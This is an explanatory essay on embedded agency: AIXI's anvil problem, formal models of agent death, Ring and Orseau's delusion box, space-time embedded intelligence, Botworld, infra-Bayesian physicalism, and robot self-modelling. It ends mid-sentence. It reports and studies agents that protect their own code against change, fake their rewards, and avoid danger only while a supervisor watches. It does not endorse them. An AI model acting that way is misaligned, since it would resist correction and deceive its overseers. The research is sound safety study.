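An agent may predict its own future actions well and still overlook that an accident could prevent them. The warehouse robot, for example, could use its arm to crush the cabinet that runs its program. In a 2008 comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and a computable version called AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. People have called this the anvil problem ever since.

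### The argument step by step

In the online glossary entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the problem to AIXI's definition, which does not account for damage to the machine that runs AIXI.

1. AIXI judges an action only by the percepts that its environment programs print in response.
2. Its formula assumes that at every later step, up to the last one it plans for, it will again choose the best action, using a complete record of the past.
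3. So none of its hypotheses can describe an event that stops this process of choosing or spoils it.
4. When AIXI considers crushing the cabinet, it therefore compares streams of percepts that it would receive and act on afterwards.
5. If it has never seen what follows, some of those streams may contain high rewards, and crushing the cabinet can look like a worthwhile experiment.

The third step is the weakest because it covers several kinds of damage. An environment program can model the robot's body in detail, including the arm, the anvil and the crushed circuit boards. But as with the scanned memory cell in Bensinger's dialogue, AIXI can't represent its next choice as depending on those circuits.

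In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth corrects Bensinger's further claim that AIXI can't represent an end to its percepts. Some of AIXI's programs run forever without printing anything more, so it does have hypotheses in which its percepts stop. However, it can't represent damage that leaves it receiving percepts but choosing badly.

### Whether AIXI would expect its percepts to stop

Such hypotheses help only if AIXI gives them enough weight, and Bensinger argues that it won't. A program that prints the record so far and then stops needs extra bits to specify when to stop, and nothing in AIXI's experience suggests that stopping is likely. He compares expecting a stop to seeing the numbers 6, 4, 2 and expecting the next item to be the word "pineapple".

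This argument assumes that a program needs a special instruction to stop printing percepts. Whether it does depends on how it extracts percepts from its simulated world. Suppose one program finds the camera's memory by searching the simulated warehouse for a certain pattern of circuits. Once the anvil has crushed those circuits, the search never ends and the program prints nothing more. A second program reads the memory at fixed coordinates, so it goes on printing whatever the wreckage there contains. If the second program is 3 bits shorter, AIXI considers continued noise 8 times as likely as silence, and it may interpret some of that noise as reward.

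Two commenters on the post disagreed about which kind of program would be shorter. Cyan, a statistician, thought that a program in which percepts survive the anvil would be longer because it must treat the cabinet as special. itaibn0 replied that every program AIXI gives much weight to already singles out the cabinet, because AIXI's percepts come from there. Nobody has settled the question, and the answer probably depends on the choice of universal machine.

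### Not knowing and being unable to represent

Hutter has told Wyeth that he doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. As Wyeth summarizes Hutter's view, an agent with a camera will watch itself act, as a person sees their own hand writing, and will build a model of its hardware from what it sees. Wyeth adds that this model may leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's choices. The robot could learn that its arm breaks under a heavy load, but the cabinet matters most here.

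Other defenders say that any learner has this problem in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. Cyan wrote that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* similarly argued that an agent that can rewrite its own code would probably replace itself with something useless, but so would any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its environment.

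Bensinger replies that agents can make the same mistake for different reasons. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen. More data would correct the newborn's error, but an agent with a bad prior might still drop the anvil after seeing any number of accidents.

The robot's builders could tell these cases apart by giving it records of 1,000 cabinets that went silent when something crushed them. If the robot only lacked data, it should now expect its own cabinet to go silent if something crushes it. If it can't apply the records to itself, it will correctly predict that the cabinet next door would go silent when crushed, but still expect its own percepts to continue.

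AIXI might pass this test in some circumstances. In itaibn0's example, one agent runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. When it loses a machine, it receives no more data from that place and its commands there have no effect. It could infer that losing all its machines would end its data and influence everywhere. AIXI can represent both outcomes, so its difficulty here is mainly a lack of experience, perhaps made worse by its prior. But it could not represent damage to its own process of choosing, however much experience it had.

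### Rewards that work like pain

Engineers might avoid the problem by penalizing dangerous actions. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia suggests that a human supervisor lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil towards its head. AIXI would then avoid the anvil without needing any concept of death. Bensinger has several objections to this proposal.

- The agent learns to predict what its supervisor thinks is dangerous. It has no reason to avoid a danger that the supervisor won't notice.
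- A small punishment may not outweigh curiosity. If the penalty is 5 points and the robot sees a 1% chance that crushing the cabinet earns 1,000, the experiment is worth 10 points on average and the robot will try it. A penalty large enough to prevent this might have to match all the reward the robot could otherwise earn, and fear of it could then dominate everything the robot does.
- The agent may notice that punishments come only when the supervisor's hand is near the button. It then has reason to test what happens when nobody is there.
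- Punishment can't teach the agent to leave its memory alone if the tampering also erases the memory of the punishment.

A pressure sensor on the cabinet that lowers the reward automatically would avoid the problem with the supervisor's hand. This is closer to pain, which a commenter called Peterdjones considers imperfect but good enough to keep most people from doing suicidally stupid things. Bensinger answers that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving. Where people don't reason about death, they depend on protections from evolution, and an artificial agent would similarly depend on its engineers. Pain-like rewards are useful during early training, but they protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen. The pressure sensor, for example, would not protect the robot from a voltage surge.

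### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give AIXI a formal notion of death without adding anything to it. If a semimeasure $\nu$ leaves some probability unassigned among the possible next percepts $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$, they interpret this shortfall as the agent's probability of dying at that step:

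$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

A policy chooses each action from a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that this model of death is equivalent to a more familiar one, in which the agent enters a "dead" state and receives a reward of zero forever. Each policy has the same expected reward in both models.

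Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. Here it can, because the reward for being dead stays at zero while all the others change.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small environment that shows the effect. In a warehouse version, the safe aisle earns 1 point per trip. The risky aisle earns 2, but half the time a falling shelf destroys the cabinet before the reward arrives. The first trip's reward counts for one half, the second's for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe aisle is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. The robot can also pull out its own power cable, which is worth 0.

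| Rewards for the safe and risky aisles | Always safe | Always risky | Pull the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | 0 |

With the original rewards, the robot takes the safe aisle. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it takes the risky one, and if they subtract 3, it pulls the cable at once. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it seeks certain death.

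They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, before improving itself much further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is hard.

Designers can avoid this effect by adding an explicit "dead" percept to the model and shifting its reward along with the others. Subtracting 3 from every reward then changes the values in the first row to −2, −7/3 and −3, and the safe aisle stays best.

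### Does the missing probability mean death?

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It comes from programs that stop printing, and a program may stop because it is a poor model, even though the world it was supposed to describe continues. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to read the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

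The agent needs a decision rule to act on such a set, and they study one called the Choquet integral. For these semimeasures, it assumes the worst continuation wherever a prediction is missing. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is worth as much as death, so both readings recommend the same actions. The readings differ after a shift in rewards, because the value of the worst continuation shifts too. If the lowest possible reward in the warehouse falls from 0 to −3, the value of the risky aisle falls from 2/3 to −7/3, just as it did with the explicit "dead" percept, so the robot no longer gains from missing predictions.

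The death reading therefore lets AIXI represent the end of its percepts, but it doesn't show that AIXI would expect that end when an anvil is about to fall on it.

### Why belief in survival grows

Even if the missing probability does mean death, AIXI can become overconfident about surviving. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, each power surge has a 10% chance of destroying the cabinet. Under the other, surges are harmless, and everything else is the same. Every time the robot survives a surge, the odds in favor of the risky hypothesis shrink by a factor of 0.9. After 20 surges they are

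$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

to 1, so the robot gives the risky hypothesis a probability of about 11% and expects the next surge to destroy it with a probability of about 1%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the real figure is still 10%. The one event that would have favored that hypothesis is the robot's destruction, and the robot couldn't have learned from it.

Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As long as AIXI survives, its belief in the true, risky environment never rises relative to its belief in a safe version of the same environment. They also prove that its estimated chance of death on the path it follows goes to zero. The second theorem is of little use when the risk is a constant 10%, because the chance of surviving forever is then zero, but the first applies to every robot that is still running.

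The robot's updating is rational. If half of all warehouses really had dangerous surges, about 11% of the robots that survived 20 surges would be in one of those warehouses. The danger is that a robot in a risky warehouse can't tell from its own history that it is among the 11%.

This overconfidence doesn't extend to dangers the agent has avoided. Suppose walking along a cliff is safe and jumping off is fatal. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it can keep believing that jumping would kill it. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI comes to believe it will live forever, but not necessarily that no action could kill it.

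### Agents whose code the world can overwrite

In the models so far, death ends the agent's percepts, but nothing rewrites the agent. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They also give the agent a "delusion box", which lets it change its observations before it receives them. A robot that could rewrite the signal from its delivery counter would have a delusion box.

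They compare four types of agent, all based on AIXI but with different goals.

| Agent's goal | With a delusion box | When the world can also overwrite its code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent that only tries to survive |
| Reaching a set goal, defined by its observations | Gives itself the observations that count as success | May find a safe place before using the box, or pursue the real goal if that is less dangerous |
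| Correct predictions | Gives itself a predictable sequence | Protects its code, but has to choose between watching for danger and avoiding prediction errors |
| Knowledge of the environment | Does not rely on the box | Protects its code so that it can keep learning, and explores more cautiously |

The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If the maximum reward per step is 1 and the agent could average 0.5 without the box, a probability above 2/3 is enough. From then on, only a change to its code can lower its reward, so protecting the code is its only remaining task. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case, in which the agent's code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and sets the box's output to zero. The agent must also be able to see what is really happening while it fakes its reward.

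An agent whose only goal is survival can be too cautious. In one example environment, a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never tries that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

Ring and Orseau argue mostly informally and call their results "statements", not theorems. Each agent in their model receives its own code as part of every observation, so unlike AIXI, it can represent that code being replaced. In this model, an agent that can represent this has a reason to protect its code whatever its other goals, even though no one designed it to fear death. The code still runs on an infinitely fast device outside the world, so the model leaves out damage to the hardware. Orseau and Ring later went further with space-time embedded intelligence, in which the world's own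 computation runs the agent.

### Learning about anvils from harmless damage

Wyeth's variant of AIXI, which helped the robot in the hot aisle by recalculating its own choices, also addresses the anvil problem. Ordinary AIXI can instead treat corrupted actions as its own moves. Wyeth compares it to someone who takes over a video game from a friend who played badly. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game, so the new player learns nothing from them about future interference.

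Let $\mu$ be the world and $f$ a computable rule that garbles the agent's actions. Let $\mu_f$ be a world with the same physics in which the garbling is one of the rules. Wyeth proves that for every sequence of percepts $e$,

$$P(e \mid \text{recalculating agent, garbled by } f, \text{ in } \mu) = P(e \mid \text{AIXI, not garbled, in } \mu_f)$$

The two agents therefore earn the same reward on average. AIXI's hypotheses already include worlds like $\mu_f$, so the recalculating agent handles interference as well as AIXI handles an ordinary environment with awkward rules.

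Wyeth uses this to argue that engineers could teach the agent to avoid anvils. Before giving it a powerful arm, they would show it a lot about the outside world and interfere with its processor in harmless ways. Suppose light pressure on the processor garbles 2% of the robot's commands, and firmer pressure garbles 10% and then 50%. The simplest explanation is a physical law connecting pressure with errors, and under that law an anvil would garble every command. If the damage were permanent, the robot might never earn another point, so it would leave the anvil alone, even though it still couldn't represent its choices as products of its processor.

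The weakness of these experiments is that the robot always recovers when the pressure stops, so it might conclude that it would also recover from the anvil. It also needs to know about the outside world, because it would have to learn from other objects, such as crushed crates, that some damage is permanent.

Wyeth admits several limits. His informal argument assumes a very good physical approximation of AIXI, but such a machine wouldn't always choose what ideal AIXI would. With more computing power, it might reinterpret its own past mistakes as corruption and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption, though he couldn't prove this. The agent learns about its hardware only through effects on its performance, so seeing that computers exist may not lead it to suspect that it runs on one. It also seems unable to reason about which of several copies it is. And, as in the hot aisle,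 the recalculation has to still work after the damage.

### Testing the warehouse robot

A builder can test for these failures without risking the cabinet by locking the robot's arm and asking what the robot expects to see and earn after someone pulls out its power cable. If it expects its deliveries to continue, the builder can give it the records of failed cabinets, then ask again about both its own cabinet and the neighboring one. Different answers for the two cabinets would suggest a fault in how the robot represents itself.

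The next test puts the robot in a simulated warehouse with a cable and no supervisor. If the robot leaves the cable alone only when someone is watching, it has learned about the supervisor rather than the cable. The builder can also subtract a constant from every reward. If the robot then pulls the cable, its self-preservation depends on the designers' arbitrary choice of zero on the reward scale.

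The builder can use harmless faults to test whether the robot generalizes. The builder might expose it to brief power cuts and mild heat but never to pressure, let it read about how processors break, and then ask it what a heavy weight on the cabinet would do. To check for overconfidence, the builder can compare the robot's estimate of the danger from surges with records from every cabinet of the same model, including those that burned out. If surges destroyed 20 of 200 cabinets, the robot shouldn't put its own risk near zero just because it has survived so far, unless it has evidence that its cabinet is sturdier.

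These tests don't cover damage to the robot's reasoning. To test for that, the builder can tell the robot that a technician will replace its stored map with a wrong one overnight, and ask where it will drive in the morning. A robot that reasons like AIXI may correctly predict the contents of its altered memory and still plan tomorrow's route as if it will have the right map. A robot that understands the threat will expect to take wrong turns, and may save a copy of the map where the technician won't change it.

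## Treating the agent as a computation run by the world

In 2011, Ring and Orseau let the world overwrite an agent's code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) takes three steps to move the computer that runs the code into the world as well.

1. *Limits on time and memory.* The designers allow the agent a fixed number of computing steps per turn, and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory together. On each turn the agent outputs an action and the program it will run next. The world can't touch the code.
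2. *Space embedding.* The code and memory move into the world. The agent proposes its next program, but the world determines which program it actually gets, so a technician could install a different one overnight. The agent no longer needs separate percepts, because anything it learns can arrive as a change to its stored bits. A computer outside the world still runs the code.
3. *Space-time embedding.* The world's own laws run the code, and the agent is just some of the world's bits. The designers no longer set a time limit, because physics determines how much computing the agent gets done.

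Once the world contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all worlds, even in the long run. For any agent, there is a world that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

### The value of a program

In the final version, the best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$ with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$, among all programs up to a chosen length. The value is

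$$V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t)\bigr]$$

- $\pi_1$ is the program that the designers put into the world. Without a length limit, the best one might be infinitely long.
- $\pi_t$ is what the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$. It may be an improved program or the remains of a crushed one.
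- $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state. It covers both the laws of the world and the designers' uncertainty about them.
- $u$ is the utility of the history so far, between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The weights sum to one.

AIXI's formula has a "max" for every future action, but this one has none. The designers make the only choice when they pick $\pi_1$, and the world's laws determine the rest.

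Orseau and Ring suggest imagining the world as Conway's Game of Life and the agent as a block of cells with a "heart", a pattern that has to survive. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

Suppose there are two candidate programs. Block keeps its heart still. Runner has machinery that dodges every glider, but at each step the machinery has a 20% chance of jamming and destroying the heart. If the world has gliders, they destroy Block's heart with probability 1/2 at each step. The first step after the start counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, and so on. Runner's value is then the same with or without gliders:

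$$V(\text{Runner}) = 0.8 \times \tfrac12 + 0.8^2 \times \tfrac14 + \cdots = \tfrac23$$

Block is worth 1 in a world without gliders and 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 in a world with them. If the designers give gliders a probability of 0.2, Block is worth 0.87 and wins, but at a probability of 0.8 it is worth 0.47 and Runner wins. Neither program contains the formula or any estimate of the danger. A longer program might watch for gliders before deciding whether to move, and it would win under the formula if watching raised its expected value enough.

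### A memory that the world can alter

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Orseau and Ring, leaves the agent's code intact but lets the world change its memory. The warehouse robot could detect some forgeries by running its program on the percepts in its record. If the record contains an action that the program would not have chosen, someone has altered the record.

But a forger can avoid this check by deleting the last part of the record, changing one observation and letting the robot continue from there. The robot's later actions will fit the altered record, because the robot relied on it when choosing them. A reliable clock would reveal the missing turns. Orseau and Ring argue informally that, even with a clock, there is no limit to how often a world could fool agents that seek reward or correct predictions, because their behavior can become predictable enough to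 forge. They expect an agent that seeks knowledge to be harder to predict, so that a world could fool it only a limited number of times.

They also prove that some worlds require random behavior. In a warehouse version, a technician resets the robot's memory to the same state every night. Each day a crate waits in whichever aisle the robot did not take on the first day. A deterministic robot starts each day with the same memory and makes the same choice, so it never finds a crate. A robot that tosses a coin finds one on half the days. If its memory were not reset, a deterministic robot could try the other aisle.

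An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which worlds would have produced its present memory state $m$, without knowing how much time has passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose

$$P(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_{t\,:\,q \text{ produces } m \text{ at step } t} \gamma_t$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of world $q$ and the weights $\gamma_t$ again sum to one. Suppose one world keeps the memory in state $m$ forever, another produces $m$ only at step 3, and both have the same prior weight. If the steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first world is 8 times as likely.

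Actions make this harder. To work out how it reached its present state, the robot needs to know what it did in earlier states, but those actions depended on the same kind of reasoning. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. They suspect there may be no uniquely right way to assign these probabilities.

### Which versions the criticisms reach

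Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of them for the agent. In a Facebook discussion that a reader copied into the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Yudkowsky called this picture "basically Cartesian" because the agent still has its own tape. Joshua Fox replied that the tape is only an aid to discussion, since the world uses it like any other and the Game of Life version has no separate region for the agent. Another participant, Tsvi BT, said that traces of a boundary remain because the designers insert the program from outside and the utility depends only on the agent's part of the world.

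The second trace is easy to remove, because Orseau and Ring allow $\pi_t$ to cover the whole world after the first step. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore applies to space embedding, where an outside computer runs the agent, and to the memory paper, where the world has no access to the code, but it mostly doesn't apply to the final version. His other objection, that the equations don't begin to explain how an agent could represent itself within a world, applies to the final version too.

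Soares objects that the designers have to supply a $\rho$ that already describes their beliefs about the world, so the framework explains little about how to form such beliefs. In the toy world, the choice between Block and Runner depended entirely on the probability the designers gave to gliders. The objection applies to all three steps, because each uses $\rho$. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior adjusted by everything the designers know, and admit they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$.

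Wyeth and Hutter criticize only the final version. They accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be a useful theory of intelligence. Tsvi BT similarly thought the formula was almost trivially correct and "just about useless".

The framework also leaves self-reference to the program. Orseau and Ring argue that it needs no separate treatment, since the highest-valued program will handle it as well as its world requires. That is true when ranking programs, but someone still has to write the program. Fallenstein and Soares studied a self-rewriting agent of this kind, in work that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2014). In their formal-logic model, a naive design can put off an important task forever. For example, the robot might prove every day that tomorrow's version of itself will repair the brakes, and so never repair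 them.

### Robots that can read each other's code

Soares and Fallenstein built a simulated world called Botworld in 2014 to make such problems concrete. It is a grid whose squares can hold robots and items. Each robot contains a register machine, a simple computer with numbered memory slots, which runs for a limited time at each step. Robots can carry items, inspect each other's registers, take each other apart and build new robots from the parts. A player's score depends on the items robots hold in the player's home square at the end, so a player can win even if the original robot is gone.

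Botworld has a boundary around each agent, but other robots can break it. The register machines have no smaller parts and give off no heat, so Botworld can't reproduce the Heating Up game. *Exploring Botworld* describes using Botworld to test theories of agents on difficult cases and to find the simplest example of each failure.

*Failures of an embodied AIXI* gives one such example, a five-step game between two robots called Rob and Omega. Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega inspects Rob's first eight registers and trades only if they contain a short program that will plainly drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

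A small hand-written program wins the $100. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, can't win if it runs on Rob's registers in the ordinary way, however many times it plays. Its actions go only to the output register, while Omega's condition concerns the registers that hold the program. The author concedes that the winning program isn't intelligent, but argues that an intelligent agent able to rewrite itself should be able to learn to do the same.

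A commenter proposed a repair in which AIXItl would choose whole programs as its actions. A wrapper would save a copy of AIXItl, run the chosen program, and then restore the copy. This would let AIXItl meet Omega's condition, so the failure depends partly on how the designers connect AIXItl to its body. However, the saved copy is also part of the world, so another robot might interfere with it. The commenter also admits that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it might die.

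*Creating a Proper Space to Design and Test Embedded Agents* later judged Botworld useful but "pretty complex".

### Which programs is the world running?

Botworld's designers know which register machine belongs to which robot, but an agent that has only a description of its world needs to find its own program in that description. In the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a reader called cousin_it explains how an agent that uses updateless decision theory might do this. The agent knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements like "if my program answers this input with 'left', the world turns out this way". To prove such a statement, the agent has to trace how the world depends on its program, so it finds its transistors without a separate bridge hypothesis. But its goals have to refer to the world's most basic level, and nobody knows how to define a crate at that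 level.

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* also looks for a program by examining what depends on it, but uses a kind of probability instead of proofs. Each hypothesis covers both program outputs and the state of the physical world. Different hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms, such as particles or fields. An agent can be uncertain about a program's output even though mathematics determines it, because the agent may not have done the calculation.

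A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world must be running. In simplified form, it changes a program's output, keeps the physical state fixed, and checks whether the hypothesis still allows the combination. Suppose program $P$ outputs 0 or 1, and the world contains one lamp.

- *The lamp is on exactly when $P$ outputs 1.* If the lamp is on and we change the output to 0, the hypothesis no longer allows the combination. The lamp carries information about the output, so the world must be running $P$.
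- *The lamp is off whatever $P$ outputs.* Changing the output leads to another combination that the hypothesis allows. Nothing here requires the world to be running $P$.

This test needs hypotheses that are sets of probability distributions. In the example with the dark lamp, the set contains every distribution over $P$'s output, so any change to the output gives a distribution that is still in the set. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would be a single distribution, for example a probability of 1/2 for each output. If we then change every 1 to a 0, $P$ outputs 0 with certainty, which contradicts the hypothesis. The test therefore counts $P$ as running, although the lamp has nothing to do with $P$. The same happens for any other single distribution, so with ordinary probability the test would count practically every program as running. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 also can't test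 whether the world is calculating 2 + 2, because it has no other answer to compare.

Kosoy had developed infra-Bayesianism, the underlying theory of sets, for wider use. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that it also solves Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills boxes based on which ones it predicts an agent will take.

### What the agent can say about itself

Each hypothesis also covers the robot's own code, so the bridge transform lets the robot find itself the way Kosoy proposed, whether it is running in its cabinet, in an identical cabinet across town or in a simulation.

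The agent's hypotheses have to leave its own future actions open, or it would face a version of the five-and-ten problem. The agent can also represent a future in which someone has pulled its power cable and the world no longer has to run its code. Its goals concern the world's computations rather than its own percepts, so they can still apply to that future.

The theory requires that utility never fall when the world runs more programs, a strange restriction on these goals that Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. It needs this restriction because the bridge transform can show that the world must be running a program, but can't show that the world isn't running it. Even if the lamp is off regardless of what $P$ outputs, $P$ might be running unseen. The agent plans for the worst case its hypotheses allow, so if it counted the running of $P$ as bad, it would have to assume $P$ was running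 no matter what the agent did.

Human preferences don't seem to work this way. Most people would rather a computer did not run a detailed simulation of someone in pain, but a utility function of this kind can't assign a lower value to a world because that program also runs in it. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution Kosoy knew required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. Kosoy had made little progress on the theory's open problems that year but had found no new problems, and still considered the theory the best guess about naturalized induction.

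### Comparing the frameworks

The table compares the final version of Orseau and Ring's framework with infra-Bayesian physicalism on the eight questions from the first section. It omits Botworld because Botworld is an environment for testing theories, and it omits agents with reflective oracles because they still have separate actions and percepts.

| Question | Space-time embedded intelligence | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
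|---|---|---|
| Which worlds does it allow? | Any that the designers' $\rho$ covers | Sets of distributions over program outputs and physical states |
| What makes a world contain the reasoner? | The designers put its program there | The world runs its code |
| How does it link physical states to percepts? | It leaves this to the program | The bridge transform derives the link from each hypothesis |
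| What about two identical cabinets? | It has no special rule and judges the whole outcome | It asks whether the world runs the code, not how many times |
| What is the prior? | The designers supply it | It favors simple hypotheses, with no extra cost for a bridge |
| How does it measure success? | By any utility over the history | By which programs run, and more can never be worse |
| Can it represent destruction? | Yes, as an ordinary change in the world's bits | Yes, as a future that doesn't require its code to run |
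| Could a small reasoner use it? | The best program fits in its world, but nobody knows how to find it | There is no practical version |

Infra-Bayesian physicalism comes closer than Orseau and Ring's framework to a theory of naturalized induction, because it explains how a reasoner could find itself in a world it did not design. Orseau and Ring's framework allows more natural goals. For example, the owner of the warehouse could ask for as little computing as possible, which the monotonicity principle of infra-Bayesian physicalism forbids.

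Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. In general, an agent can't safely learn which physical hypothesis is true, because testing one may lead to an irreversible mistake. It can learn the outputs of programs if it has ample computing power and the side effects of computing don't matter, but in the Heating Up game those side effects do matter.

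## Giving a robot a model of its own body

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no practical version, but engineers have spent at least twenty years building robots that model their own bodies. They call these models self-models. A typical self-model predicts where the robot's body parts will be, or how they will move, after a given command.

Most robots get such a model from their designers, as drawings and equations. A self-modelling robot learns its own, usually in six steps:

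1. It moves its joints, often at random.
2. It records its commands and what its sensors or cameras report.
3. It fits a model that predicts the reports from the commands.
4. It plans by trying out movements in the model before making them.
5. It compares the model's predictions with what happens.
6. If they differ too much, it collects new data and refits the model.

Suppose a collision bends the warehouse robot's arm, so the gripper closes 8 cm to the left of every crate. The robot discovers the error in the fifth step, and the sixth step lets it aim correctly with the bent arm.

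### A robot that lost part of a leg

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that built a model of its own body. It had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors, and it started with no information about how its limbs were connected. After each movement, a program searched for 15 body plans that could explain the tilt readings so far. The robot then made the movement for which the 15 plans gave the most different predictions, because the result would best distinguish between them. After 16 rounds, the program used the best plan to work out a gait in simulation, and the robot walked with it.

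In 30 runs of each method, the robot found the right arrangement of limbs 13 times by choosing informative movements, but only 7 or 8 times with the two methods that chose movements at random. After part of a leg broke off, it estimated the leg's new length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random methods. It then found a different gait and kept moving forward.

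Even the best method failed in 17 of the 30 runs. The hypothesis class was also narrow. Every candidate was a flat arrangement of eight limbs. After the damage, the program could vary only the limbs' sizes, so it could discover a shortened leg but not a loose joint.

### Modelling the whole body

*A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes a later robot by Lipson and Robert Kwiatkowski that used a neural network as its self-model. An arm with four joints recorded about 1,000 random trajectories. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the real arm to within about 4 cm. The arm then succeeded at picking up objects and dropping them into a container 100% of the time when it recalibrated its position between steps, and 44% of the time when it relied on the model without feedback.

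A model that predicts only the gripper's position can't tell the robot whether its elbow will hit a shelf. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, therefore trained a network to answer questions about any point in space:

$$d = F(x, q)$$

Here $x$ is the point, $q$ is the list of joint angles, and $d$ is the distance from the point to the surface of the robot's body. If $d$ is zero for a point on an obstacle, the robot would touch the obstacle in that pose. For the training data, five depth cameras recorded a real arm in 7,888 poses, at about eight seconds per pose. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In a simulated test with a block in the way, it produced 95 plans that it predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were.

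The same model can help diagnose damage. When it no longer matches the camera images, a program searches for the joint angles that best explain the pose they show. Chen and colleagues disconnected one motor, leaving its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The search returned about 90 degrees for that joint whatever angle the robot commanded, so the motor had to be broken. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles agreed with the commands, so the body's shape had to be different. The model adapted after 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training.

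As in the choice between repainted crates and swapped camera cables, the robot has to decide which of its beliefs to revise. Chen and colleagues assume that only one of the two kinds of change has happened and leave combinations to future work.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. They collected 12,000 small images of a four-jointed arm and used 10,000 of them to develop the model. They then swapped one part of the arm for a bent one and refitted the model on sets of 10 to 10,000 new images. After refitting, the model's predictions matched the arm again.

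The robot's designers helped it by building the rotations of the first two joints into the model. The software also picked the arm out of each image by its color and by removing everything that stayed still, which works only if nothing else moves. The robot therefore never had to find out which moving object was its own body, as it would in a warehouse full of forklifts. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that blur and noise seriously degrade visual self-models, but that cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background restored most of the performance.

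### Telling "what I moved" from "what moved"

A robot can identify its body by learning which things respond to its commands. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, trained a network that looks at one image $I$ of a robot and estimates, for every point $x$ in space, how far the point will move when the command changes:

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

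The change in the command is $\delta u$, with one entry for each motor or other actuator. The matrix $J$, called a Jacobian, describes how the point moves when each entry changes. For training, 12 cameras filmed a robot for two to three hours as it carried out random commands. Software tracked how the pixels moved between images, and training adjusted the network's estimates of $J$ until they predicted this movement. The network learned which actuator moves which part of the body without anyone labelling the parts.

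After training, a single camera was enough for control. A 16-jointed robot hand reached its target pose with errors below 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. Li and colleagues also hung 350 g of weights from a soft robotic platform, which made it tilt visibly. With no retraining, the platform still came within 7.3 mm of its target, because the controller kept using the camera image to correct the platform's position.

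Random commands are what make the separation possible. Suppose turning one motor of the warehouse robot's arm by a degree moves the gripper 10 mm, while a forklift drives past in the background. For a single motor and a single direction of movement, the best estimate of a point's sensitivity is

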